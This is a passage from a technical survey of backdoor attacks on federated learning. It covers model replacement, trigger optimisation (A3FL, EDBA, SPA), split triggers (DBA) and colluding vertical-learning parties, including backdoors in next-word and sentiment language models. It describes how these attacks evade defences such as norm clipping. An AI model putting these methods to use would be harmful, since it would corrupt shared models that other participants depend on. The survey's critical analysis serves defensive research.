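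The attacker can do this for any input, which Liu and colleagues call the dirty-label version, or only for inputs whose real embeddings resemble a chosen source class, which they call the clean-label version. Despite the names, neither version changes a training label.

In the linear example, an attacker facing three honest parties must amplify the malicious embedding until it counts for more than three normal ones. In the experiments, ASR rose with $\eta$, usually levelled off at some value of $\eta$ above 3, and typically dropped once $\eta$ exceeded 6. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to detection and partly to errors in favour of other classes. The second reason is more relevant where no detector is running, because amplifying an imperfect estimate also amplifies any evidence it contains for the wrong class.

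The next table shows how ASR changed with the number of passive parties, only one of which was malicious.

| Passive parties (MNIST / CINIC-10) | MNIST | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 2 / 2 | 97.23% | 94.29% |
| 4 / 4 | 93.97% | 91.87% |
| 7 / 8 | 84.11% | 77.92% |
| 14 / 16 | 77.66% | 75.14% |
| 28 / 32 | 70.78% | 54.25% |

These figures are approximate. The standard deviation was 17.78 points with 14 parties on MNIST, and the four-party result on CINIC-10 was 88.54% in the main comparison but 91.87% here.

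Enough amplification would cancel dilution completely if the top model were linear and the attacker's estimate perfect, so the decline probably also reflects a poorer estimate. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CINIC-10 images 32, so at the bottom of the table each party may have held a single column of pixels. One column contains little information about whether a photograph shows a truck. Still, 54.25% is far above the 10% expected by chance with ten balanced classes.

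Liu and colleagues also kept four passive parties and varied the attacker's influence by changing the learning rates. When the honest parties used a learning rate of 1 and the attacker used 0.01, ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.08% to 2.51%. When the honest parties used 0.01 and the attacker used 1, ASR was 97.96%. A bottom model that learns faster produces more informative embeddings, and the top model presumably gives them more weight. The number of parties is therefore only a rough measure of how much the attacker's influence is diluted, because one influential party can outweigh several weak ones.

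Amplification also makes the attack easier to detect. Liu and colleagues tested a defence in which the active party records the length of the longest embedding each party sends once training has stabilised. At inference, it replaces any embedding longer than this. ASR fell to 0.08% on MNIST and 6.55% on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 36.47% on CIFAR-10 and 62.78% on CINIC-10. Embeddings from honest parties vary more on the harder datasets, so an amplified average can still be shorter than the longest of them.

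### Backdoor or inference-time attack?

Liu and colleagues call their triggerless method a backdoor attack because it makes the model give a chosen answer on demand, although it implants nothing. *VTarbel* defines a backdoor attack as one that alters training, and an adversarial attack as one that follows the protocol during training and manipulates inputs at inference. By that definition, the triggerless method is an adversarial attack.

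Defences against the triggerless attack cannot rely on finding poisoned training samples, because there are none. Anti-backdoor learning, which looks for such samples and makes the model unlearn them, reduced the attack's ASR on MNIST only from 93.97% to 91.52%. The active party instead has to check the embeddings it receives at inference or limit how much any one party can influence a prediction.

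The attacker may not need a backdoor. If a passive party can get the prediction it wants by changing its embedding at inference, poisoning may add little beyond the risk of detection during training.

An adversarial dominating input, which Pang and colleagues introduced, is designed to do the opposite of dilution. It steers the prediction so strongly that the other parties' contributions become negligible. In the linear example, a push of 7 points outweighs honest evidence worth 6, but to dominate, the push would have to exceed the most that the honest parties could contribute on any sample.

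Pang and colleagues search for such inputs by repeatedly altering the attacker's features, guided by a saliency score that measures how much the other parties' features affect the prediction. They also point out a financial motive for the attack, since federated projects often pay participants according to how important their contributions are, and a party that makes the others look unimportant can deprive them of rewards.

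*VTarbel* uses the model's predictions instead of labelled samples. The attacker first submits some unaltered inputs and records the predicted labels. It uses these labels to train a surrogate classifier and an estimate of the active party's anomaly detector. It then alters its remaining inputs so that the surrogate assigns them to the target class and the estimated detector accepts them.

With two parties and a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, the attacker used 1,000 of its 10,000 test inputs for this preparation. The attack success rate over all 10,000 was 90.28%, which implies that about 99% of the altered inputs succeeded. The count includes images that already belonged to the target class. The attack also requires the active party to return its predictions, which not every vertical system would do.

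*VTarbel*'s ASR gradually fell as the number of parties rose from two to ten. The paper attributes this to dilution and to a less accurate surrogate, since each party had fewer features. Which features the attacker holds also seems to matter. On flattened MNIST images, ASR was 38.84% when each party held half of the pixel list, but 91.97% when the attacker held a random 60% of the pixels. A random selection covers the whole digit, whereas half of a flattened image may contain only the digit's top or bottom.

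### Colluding parties

Several attackers can reduce dilution by pushing towards the same class. In the linear example, if five of ten equal parties collude, their task is no harder than that of one attacker against one honest party. Lee and colleagues tested a three-stage cooperative attack with five attackers among ten parties.

The attackers infer labels locally, without using gradients from the server. Before training starts, each attacker shares its raw features with the attackers it is connected to, which gives them all a fuller view of each sample. Each attacker then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses samples into short vectors and can generate new samples from such vectors. An additional loss term uses a few hundred labelled samples to pull target-class vectors together and push other classes away. A classifier trained on these vectors lists the samples that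 it confidently assigns to the target class.

**Agreeing on samples.** One attacker collects the lists and keeps the samples that appear on more than half of them.

The attackers poison up to 1% of the data by replacing their real features with generated target-class features and adding a bright pattern as a shared trigger. They either split one large pattern according to which part of the image each attacker holds, or each add a small pattern of their own.

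Lee and colleagues measured attack success rate on random test samples from outside the target class. They added voting and trigger splitting to VILLAIN and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL so that the attacks could be used by several attackers.

| Dataset | Cooperative attack | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.89% | 53.29% | 36.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.23% | 41.57% | 63.40% |
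| CIFAR-10 | 93.95% | 67.10% | 36.45% |

VILLAIN did much better here than in Liu and colleagues' tests, where one of four passive parties was malicious. The difference is consistent with dilution, although the two studies used different networks and label-inference methods. The cooperative attack's advantage also came partly from using more labelled samples than the baselines and a brighter trigger than BadVFL's white square.

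When attackers used separate small patterns, voting on which samples to poison raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.22% to 73.67% on MNIST and from 34.45% to 98.79% on CIFAR-10. Without a vote, each attacker followed its own list, so many samples carried only part of the trigger and kept most of their real features. Replacing real features with generated ones also raised ASR, from 12.13% to 97.65% on CIFAR-10 when the attackers divided one pattern among themselves.

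Lee and colleagues then compared two, four and eight attackers while keeping the trigger's total area at 32 pixels. The attack success rate generally rose with the number of attackers, and because the area was fixed, a larger trigger does not explain the gain. But more attackers also meant fewer honest parties, more shared features and more votes, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

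Adding links between attackers also tended to raise the attack success rate (ASR). Lee and colleagues started with attackers connected in a line, each sharing features only with its neighbours, and added links until every attacker was connected to every other. In a larger test with ten attackers among 20 clients, the groups with the fewest links could not agree on any samples to poison on MNIST and SVHN, so they poisoned none. The attack's effect on the top model's gradients grew quickly with the first few added links and then levelled off.

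They also prove a bound on how far the attack can keep training from converging. With suitably decreasing learning rates, the part of the bound that never disappears is

$$2K\delta(\rho),$$

where $K$ is the number of participants, including the server, and $\delta(\rho)$ limits how much the attackers distort each gradient when their network has connectivity $\rho$. That $\delta$ grows with $\rho$ is an assumption, which the gradient measurements broadly support. The bound concerns the training of the main task and does not predict ASR.

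Collusion helps only if the attackers share a target. In a five-party setup on NUS-WIDE, Zhao and colleagues found that two attackers with the same target achieved a substantially higher attack success rate than one attacker alone, while two with different targets interfered with each other and did significantly worse.

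## Keeping a trigger effective when client models are averaged

A malicious client in horizontal federated learning can easily plant a backdoor in its own copy of the model, but the backdoor is harder to preserve in the shared model through the server's averaging and later rounds of honest training.

### Averaging and model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write one round of training as

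$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big),$$

where $G^t$ is the shared model, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $n$ is the total number of clients and $m$ is the number taking part in the round. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the new model is the plain average of the returned ones.

An attacker that only trains on poisoned data gets $\eta/n$ of its change into the shared model. Suppose it wants the shared model to become a backdoored model $X$. Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

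$$\tilde L = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big).$$

The attacker does not know the last sum, which contains the honest clients' changes. Near the end of training these changes roughly cancel, so the attacker can leave the sum out and submit

$$\tilde L \approx G^t + \gamma\,(X-G^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}.$$

In model replacement, the attacker multiplies its update by $\gamma$ to offset the averaging. In their image tests, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and $\eta = 1$, so $\gamma = 100$. Suppose a single attacker's backdoor needs a certain weight to rise from 0.20 to 0.50. If the attacker submits 0.50, the shared weight rises by 0.30/100, to 0.203. If it submits 0.20 + 100 × 0.30 = 30.20, the shared weight rises to 0.50. If the nine honest clients each lower the weight by 0.05, together they reduce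 the shared weight by only 0.0045.

The backdoors in these tests needed no pattern added to the images. One made a CIFAR-10 classifier label green cars as birds, and another made it label cars in front of striped walls as birds. After a single attack round, the shared model misclassified almost all the triggered test images, with no effect on main-task accuracy. However, the test images were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs, so the test was narrow. Ordinary poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor in one round. Over 100 rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well with model replacement as one controlling 20% did with ordinary poisoning.

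### Why a limit on update size blunts replacement

Model replacement depends on sending a very large update, so the server can weaken it by limiting the size of updates. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, study norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$ to that length:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2/M)}.$$

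In the example with 100 clients, suppose $X - G^t$ has length 2, about the same as an honest update. The attacker multiplies it by 100 and sends an update of length 200. If the server limits updates to length 3, it shrinks this one to 3, and the attacker moves the shared model by only 0.03, or 1.5% of the way to $X$. The attacker's influence falls from 100 times that of an honest client to 1.5 times.

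Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens by certain writers as ones. With one malicious client in every round, a limit of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on the main task, even though the attacker knew the limit and trained within it. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the updates partly compensated. Without a defence, the attack was much weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

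Clipping does little against an attacker that takes part repeatedly and sends updates of ordinary size. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that reruns published attacks under common conditions, tested this kind of attack and one-round model replacement, both with a fixed patch as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the attack success rate (ASR) of model replacement from 99.4% to 0.0%, but it cut the ASR of repeated poisoning without scaling only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

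### How honest training wears a backdoor away

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors gradually became less successful after the attack round. The striped-wall backdoor lasted better than the green-car one, perhaps because honest clients had more images resembling green cars and trained the model to classify them correctly.

"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" also describes an attack on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The backdoor made the model complete a certain sentence with the attacker's word, and it lasted longer when the sentence was unusual. Word embeddings make up 94% of this model's weights, and each client updates only the embeddings of words in its own posts, so honest clients rarely change the weights that a rare sentence uses. A later attack, Neurotoxin, applies the same idea to other networks by putting the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom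 change much.

The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate made a fixed-patch backdoor slower to establish but more persistent, because each round of honest updates also changed the model less. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image tests, the shared model moved only a tenth as far in each round as it would under plain averaging, so some of the persistence they observed may come from the server's settings. Lifespans of 100 rounds in two different studies are therefore not necessarily comparable.

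### The mismatch between local and shared models

In horizontal federated learning, trigger mismatch is the difference between the model the attacker fitted its trigger to and the model it later attacks. The attacker can fit the trigger to its own local model or to the shared model it received that round. Averaging then produces a different model, and every later round changes it again. If clients keep some layers private, their models differ even more from the one the attacker used.

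Suppose the server takes a plain average of ten linear models, and a frog's ordinary features put "frog" ahead of "truck" by 3 points. The attacker trains its local model until the trigger adds 8 points for "truck", so the attack works locally. If the trigger adds nothing in the nine honest models, it adds only 0.8 points in the average, and the attack fails.

Now suppose the attacker first optimises the trigger so that it adds 2.5 points in the shared model without any poisoning. The honest clients start from that model, and their training isn't aimed at removing the effect. If their copies keep the 2.5 points and the attacker's has 8, the average is 3.05, and the attack succeeds. An optimised trigger therefore relies less on poisoning, but it depends on the honest models keeping a weakness that the attacker found in an earlier version of the shared model.

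In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested F3BA, an earlier attack that optimises its trigger, with five malicious clients out of 100. Its attack success rate (ASR) reached 100% on the attacker's local model as soon as the attack began, but was below 20% on the shared model for the first few rounds.

### A3FL: fitting the trigger to a model that unlearns it

The attacker cannot predict how the shared model will change, because it sees neither the honest clients' data nor the server's defences. A3FL prepares for a bad case instead, in which someone knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The objective is

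$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x\oplus\delta),\tau)+\lambda\,\ell(f_{\theta'_t}(x\oplus\delta),\tau)\big],\qquad \theta'_t=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus\delta),y)\big].$$

Here $x\oplus\delta$ is an input with the trigger, $\tau$ is the target class, $y$ is the true label, $\theta_t$ is the current shared model and $\theta'_t$ is a copy that learns to classify triggered inputs correctly. The attacker alternates between the two problems:

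1. It adjusts the trigger so that both models assign triggered inputs to the target class.
2. It trains the copy for one step to give those inputs their true labels.
3. After repeating this, it trains its local model on data of which 25% carries the trigger and the target label, and sends the update.

The factor $\lambda$ shrinks as the copy moves away from the shared model, because a copy that had completely unlearned the trigger would be of little use to the attacker.

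Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 100 clients, and the server picked ten of them at random in each round. The attack lasted from round 1,900 to round 2,000. On CIFAR-10 with norm clipping and one malicious client, A3FL's attack success rate (ASR) was 99.75%, while none of the other attacks exceeded 13.9%. The researchers put the trigger on every test input, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

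With five malicious clients and norm clipping, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack ended, whereas the other attacks' ASRs soon fell below 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran A3FL with and without the unlearning copy, using 20 malicious clients and plain averaging.

| Rounds after the attack | ASR without the unlearning copy | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
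| 500 | 93.35% | 97.66% |
| 1,000 | 69.01% | 84.65% |

The copy made no difference during the attack but helped later. Even so, a trigger fitted only to the current shared model kept more than two thirds of its success for 1,000 rounds, so ordinary trigger optimisation seems to explain much of A3FL's persistence.

### EDBA: separating the backdoor from the main task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that honest updates dilute a backdoor because it is too closely tied to the main task. Their attack, EDBA, looks for a trigger $T$ that makes the model's output as different as possible from its output for the same input without the trigger:

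$$T^*=\arg\max_T \sum_x d\big(f_\theta(x+T),\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The distance $d$ is large when the two output vectors have a low cosine similarity. The attacker then trains its local model to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\Big(\sum_{x\in D_p}\ell(f_\theta(x+T),\tau)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\Big)+\gamma\,\lVert\theta-\theta_g\rVert,$$

where $D_p$ and $D_c$ are the poisoned and clean parts of its data $D$. The last term, in which $\gamma$ is now a penalty weight, keeps the local model close to the shared model $\theta_g$. Wang and colleagues call this a min-max method because the attacker maximises the distance in one step and minimises the training loss in the next.

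The trigger objective does not include the target class, so a trigger optimised with it alone might make the model classify a frog as a ship and a truck as a bird. The relabelled samples in the second step give all triggered inputs the same target. Wang and colleagues contrast their trigger with adversarial perturbations, which only need to cause a mistake. The difference may be small in practice, because pushing an output far from a correct prediction usually causes a mistake.

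The experiments used 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In one test, a malicious client took part in every tenth round for 200 rounds, the rate expected if 1% of clients were malicious and clients were selected at random. With data spread unevenly across clients, the attack success rate reached 95.71% on CIFAR-10 and 90.87% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The paper also compares EDBA with other attacks on CIFAR-10, apparently with 25% of clients malicious and random selection. The table gives ASR for four of the attacks. Under the median defence, the server takes the middle value of each parameter instead of the average.

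| Defence | Fixed patch | Scaled updates | A3FL | EDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.43% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Norm clipping | 3.03% | 10.31% | 99.95% | 99.75% |
| Median | 10.43% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.84% |
| FLAME | 9.27% | 10.14% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Wang and colleagues describe earlier attacks, including A3FL, as inconsistent and easily weakened by defences such as FLAME. Their own figures do not support this for A3FL, which matched or beat EDBA's ASR with no defence and under all six defences they tested. The fixed patch's 9.43% is surprisingly low, since Dao and colleagues measured 58.2% for a fixed patch with only 10% of clients malicious. A patch may also be a poor baseline because its success can depend on details such as colour, as Herath and colleagues found.

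To test persistence, Wang and colleagues removed the malicious clients after round 400 and continued training under FLAME. EDBA's success stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds, while the fixed patch and Neurotoxin became less effective. The comparison with the fixed patch is not very informative, because the patch had barely worked under FLAME even before the clients were removed. Adding EDBA's trigger to A3FL made the backdoor succeed sooner and kept its success higher afterwards.

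### SPA: merging the backdoor with the target class

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPA* that training on false labels makes the backdoor a separate task. They say this produces unusual updates, which defences can detect and updates from honest clients can dilute. SPA instead trains the model to give triggered inputs the same internal features as genuine members of the target class.

The attacker first optimises the trigger on the current shared model:

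$$\min_\delta\ -\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{x\in D_a}\log p_\tau(x\oplus\delta)+\frac{1}{|D_\tau|}\sum_{x\in D_\tau}s\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x\oplus\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\tau$ is the probability the model gives to the target class, $\phi$ is its internal feature vector, $D_a$ is the attacker's data and $D_\tau$ is the part of it that belongs to the target class. The first term steers triggered inputs towards the target class. Without the minus sign, which the published formula omits, it would steer them away. The distance $s$ in the second term measures the difference in direction between the two feature vectors, so this term stops the trigger from making an image of a truck look less like one to the model.

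The attacker then trains its local model to minimise

$$W\big(\phi_\theta(x\oplus\delta),\,\phi_\theta(x_\tau)\big)+\lambda\,W\big(\phi_\theta(x),\,\phi_{\theta_t}(x)\big),$$

where $x_\tau$ is a target-class sample. $W$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two sets of vectors onto many random lines and compares how the points spread out along each line. The first term pulls triggered inputs towards the target class, and the second keeps the features of clean inputs close to those in the shared model. SPA never trains on a false label, though it still uses true labels to pick out the target-class samples.

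Zhu and colleagues tested one attacker among 100 clients, with ten clients selected at random in each round, so the attacker took part in about ten of the 100 rounds in the attack window. Without a defence, SPA's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.91%, compared with 98.86% for A3FL, 67.03% for ordinary poisoning and 63.79% for Neurotoxin. On a traffic-sign dataset, all six attacks exceeded 96%, so that task does not distinguish good methods from mediocre ones.

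In a longer test with three attackers, SPA's ASR stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. A3FL lasted about as long, but Zhu and colleagues point out that A3FL needs much more computation.

An ablation study also removed parts of SPA to measure how much each contributed to ASR on the shared model. All the versions below include the term that protects clean features.

| Method | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
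|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning with false labels | 67.03% |
| Feature alignment only | 68.05% |
| Feature alignment and an optimised trigger | 94.37% |
| Full SPA, including the consistency term | 99.91% |

Feature alignment alone was no more successful than ordinary poisoning. Most of the gain came from optimising the trigger, which A3FL also does. Alignment might still help SPA get past defences or last longer, but this comparison covers only the end of the attack.

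### Are separating and merging really opposites?

EDBA and SPA seem to explain persistence in contradictory ways. Wang and colleagues argue that honest training leaves a separate backdoor intact, while Zhu and colleagues argue that it preserves a merged one by continuing to teach the model the target class's features.

However, the two methods measure different distances. EDBA moves a triggered frog image away from its clean version, while SPA moves it towards truck images. An attack can do both at once. The methods conflict mainly on inputs that already belong to the target class, such as trucks, because EDBA's trigger objective pushes a triggered truck away from a clean truck, while SPA's consistency term keeps them close.

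Neither study tests the other's method, and both report success rates too close to 100% to show which approach is better. A more informative experiment would use the same optimised trigger twice, once with false labels and once with feature alignment, and follow both models for 1,000 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues tested three attackers who each wanted a different target class, and the results offer some evidence for merging. Under ordinary poisoning, only one attacker succeeded and the average ASR was 31.88%, which resembles the interference that Zhao and colleagues saw in vertical learning. SPA averaged 99.91%, as one would expect if each backdoor became part of its own target class. But A3FL, which trains on false labels, averaged 95.61%, so trigger optimisation could again explain most of the improvement.

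### What holds up in independent tests

Dao and colleagues' BackFed tests were more uniform than the original ones. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server selected clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, with ten selected per round. The tests on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, used 3,550 clients, with 30 selected per round.

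The table shows results under plain averaging. ASR is averaged over the last 30 attack rounds, and lifespan is the number of later rounds for which ASR stayed above 50%. The maximum lifespan appears to be 299. The edge-case attack uses rare but real images instead of an added pattern. IBA trains a small network to generate its trigger.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, ASR | FEMNIST, lifespan |
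|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A3FL's main claims hold up on CIFAR-10, at least with 10% of clients malicious and for 300 rounds. On FEMNIST, A3FL did slightly worse than a fixed patch. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images leave less room for optimising a trigger, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because IBA worked very well on the same images. A3FL had to fit its trigger into a 4×4 square, a restriction that Dao and colleagues do not list for IBA, so trigger size may matter more than the dataset.

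Dao and colleagues also found an error in A3FL's official code that let triggered images contain pixel values outside the valid range. Correcting it made the attack significantly weaker, so the original result of 99.75% with a single malicious client is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues say they followed the original implementations, so their figures for A3FL may be affected by the same error.

Poisoning explains only part of the optimised triggers' success. On CIFAR-10, ASR reached up to 60% before the malicious clients had poisoned their local models. A trigger may therefore remain effective for a long time partly because it exploits a weakness that honest clients, who do not train against it, never remove. None of the persistence tests described here tracks the same trigger on an unpoisoned model.

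The evidence for Neurotoxin is weaker. Its original tests used the same dataset for poisoning and for measuring success, and Dao and colleagues found that its effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients shared their training data. When malicious clients held different data, each protected a different set of parameters, and their combined changes overlapped more with honest clients' changes. An attack that splits the trigger among several clients also did much worse when the server did not select those clients together.

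Model replacement remained powerful on text when nothing limited the size of updates. In BackFed's tests on next-word prediction and tweet sentiment classification, 10% of clients attacked for 200 rounds, and ASR stayed above 95% during the attack and for the 200 rounds after it. This fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' finding that backdoors in language models can persist. BackFed does not include EDBA or SPA, so the evidence for their persistence comes only from the studies that introduced them.

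Lifespans also depend on the 50% threshold. The edge-case attack has a lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 because its ASR was already below 50% when the attack ended, not because honest training erased it. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies attacks on federated surveillance systems, found that a backdoor can settle at a lower success rate and remain active. Under plain averaging, continuous attacks reached an average peak success of 77.1% and occasional attacks reached 56.7%, but the occasional attacks were especially hard to detect and long-lasting. A backdoor that works 40% of the time would have a recorded lifespan of zero, but it may still be useful to an attacker who can try many times.

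## Splitting a trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients in horizontal federated learning can give them all the same trigger or give each one a different piece of it. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving each client a different piece, which it called the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). It reported that the resulting backdoors were stronger, more persistent and harder to detect than those from one client using the whole trigger. Later experiments suggest that most of this advantage comes from having more malicious clients.

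### How the distributed backdoor attack works

In Xie and colleagues' main image experiments, the trigger is four short white bars near the top left corner, and four malicious clients each train on one of them:

1. Each malicious client adds its own bar to some of its images and changes their labels to the target class. On CIFAR-10, it does this to five images in every batch of 64 and labels them "bird".
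2. It trains on these images and its clean ones, then sends its update as usual.
3. At inference, the attacker puts all four bars on an image.

No client trains on the full trigger pattern. Splitting the trigger also works on tables of loan records, where three clients each set two features slightly above their usual maximum values.

Xie and colleagues used two attack schedules. In repeated attacks, every malicious client took part in every round. In one-time attacks, each malicious client took part once, in a different round from the others, and amplified its update as in model replacement. The attack success rate excluded test inputs that already belonged to the target class.

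With repeated attacks, DBA had a higher ASR than a single attacker on all four datasets. Its backdoor also lasted longer after a one-time attack. On MNIST, its ASR was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker. One test of stealth used FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates repeatedly resemble one another. Under this defence, DBA's ASR on MNIST reached 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

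These comparisons matched the total number of trigger pixels but not the number of attackers. Four clients that each used a quarter of the trigger added about as many pixels in total as one client that used all of it, but they poisoned about four times as many images. In the repeated attacks, they also supplied four of the ten updates in each round, while the single client supplied one.

On MNIST, the FoolsGold defence gave each DBA client a weight of at least 0.99 and the single attacker a weight of 1.00, so it hardly penalised either attack. DBA's clients had a combined weight of 3.98, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this larger total explains why DBA succeeded.

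An appendix to the DBA paper reports a test in which the single attacker injected its backdoor four times, with about a quarter as many poisoned images in each batch. DBA did better on the loan data and MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The paper describes this test as not entirely fair, because one client could attack four times while each DBA client attacked once. When the single attacker instead used a quarter of its data each time, DBA's backdoor still lasted longer.

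### Separating the split from the number of attackers

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients. None compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same clients. They then made this comparison themselves in 875 training runs, mainly with three set-ups:

- One attacker uses the whole trigger.
- Four attackers each use the whole trigger.
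- Four attackers each use one piece, as in DBA.

Comparing one attacker with four, all using the whole trigger, measures the effect of adding attackers. Comparing those four with the same four using only pieces of the trigger measures the effect of splitting it. The clients, their data and the order in which the server selects them are the same in every run.

Lian and colleagues define the attacker budget as five quantities: the number of malicious clients, the updates they submit, the samples they poison, their total weight in the average, and the trigger pixels they add. A split-trigger attack cannot match a whole-trigger attack on all five. Suppose four clients each poison 100 images and the whole trigger has 24 pixels. They add 9,600 pixels if every image gets the whole trigger, but only 2,400 if each client uses a quarter of it. Poisoning only 25 images per client with the whole trigger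 would match the pixel count but not the number of poisoned images. The main comparison matches everything except pixels, and a supplementary one matches pixels instead of images.

In the main tests, the server selected ten of 100 clients at random in each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. The table gives the ASR, averaged over five runs, at the end of the attack and after the honest rounds. The ASR again excludes inputs from the target class. The MLP is a simple fully connected network, and the CNN is a small convolutional one.

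| Dataset and network | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7% → 81.6% | 99.3% → 97.5% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5% → 18.4% | 92.0% → 67.3% | 36.0% → 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9% → 62.3% | 97.8% → 96.1% | 99.4% → 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9% → 19.0% | 94.4% → 79.3% | 40.6% → 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% → 17.2% | 87.0% → 53.2% | 86.4% → 43.6% |
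| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% → 23.7% | 81.1% → 60.8% | 75.4% → 44.3% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, four attackers reached an ASR of 86.4% with the split trigger and 87.0% with the whole trigger, and more of the whole trigger's success survived honest training. The usual comparison uses a baseline of 51.5%, so it would make splitting look responsible for a gain that the same attackers also achieved without it.

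Adding attackers raised ASR in every run Lian and colleagues measured, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the setting. The largest average gain came from a test with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the largest was 64.6 points.

Splitting changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions of the attack had the same opportunity for tuning. This range excludes the much larger losses on the small CNNs in the table. For those models, the researchers set local training to two passes through the data, the fewest that made the whole trigger work. With six passes, the split trigger beat the whole one by 0.8 to 8.7 points on average, although individual MNIST runs still varied widely. The size of the loss therefore depended more on the amount of local training than on splitting.

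Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's one-time attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, DBA's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker that injected its backdoor once, much as Xie and colleagues had found. However, four attackers that each used the whole trigger beat that single attacker by 22.8 points. A single attacker that injected the whole trigger four times came within 6.1 points of those four and did better than DBA on average, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 result in Xie and colleagues' appendix.

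The number of malicious updates therefore seems to matter more than the number of clients that submit them. But when the server selects clients at random, an attacker can submit more updates mainly by controlling more clients. In the main tests, one client would take part in about 20 of the 200 attack rounds, while four would submit about 80 updates in total.

### What a model learns from the pieces

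DBA's name and design suggest that the server's averaging combines the pieces into one trigger. Xie and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that the model still classifies correctly with any one of the trigger's four bars, but classifies as a 2 with all four. A few such images are not enough to establish whether misclassification generally requires the whole pattern.

Lian and colleagues define that requirement as necessary composition. If $\text{ASR}(S)$ is the attack success rate with only the pieces in set $S$ present, a backdoor with $k$ pieces has necessary composition when

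$$\text{ASR}(\{1,\dots,k\})\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ASR}(S)\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every incomplete set } S.$$

They set $\tau$ to 80% and $\epsilon$ to 20%. Pieces are independently effective if at least one of them reaches 80% by itself.

None of the 60 models trained on pieces had necessary composition. In 19 of them, a single piece worked at least 80% of the time. In another 24, the full trigger worked at least 80% of the time and no single piece did, but some incomplete set of pieces worked more than 20% of the time. In the other 17, even the full trigger worked less than 80% of the time.

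In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. For example, if a model's full-trigger ASR were 90%, a piece that achieved 86% of that would have an ASR of about 77%.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose an image of a frog scores 4 points higher for "frog" than for "truck" without the trigger, and each bar adds separately to the "truck" score. If the attackers train on the whole trigger, their loss is low once the four bars together add 8 points, so each bar may add only 2, which is too few to change the prediction by itself. If each attacker trains on one bar, the loss stays high until that bar adds about 8 points, which is enough to change the prediction without the other bars.

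This example also implies that all four bars together should be far stronger on the model trained with pieces. This was not the case on CIFAR-10 when the bars were close together, so the effects of nearby pieces probably do not simply add up.

### Why moving the pieces to the corners can help

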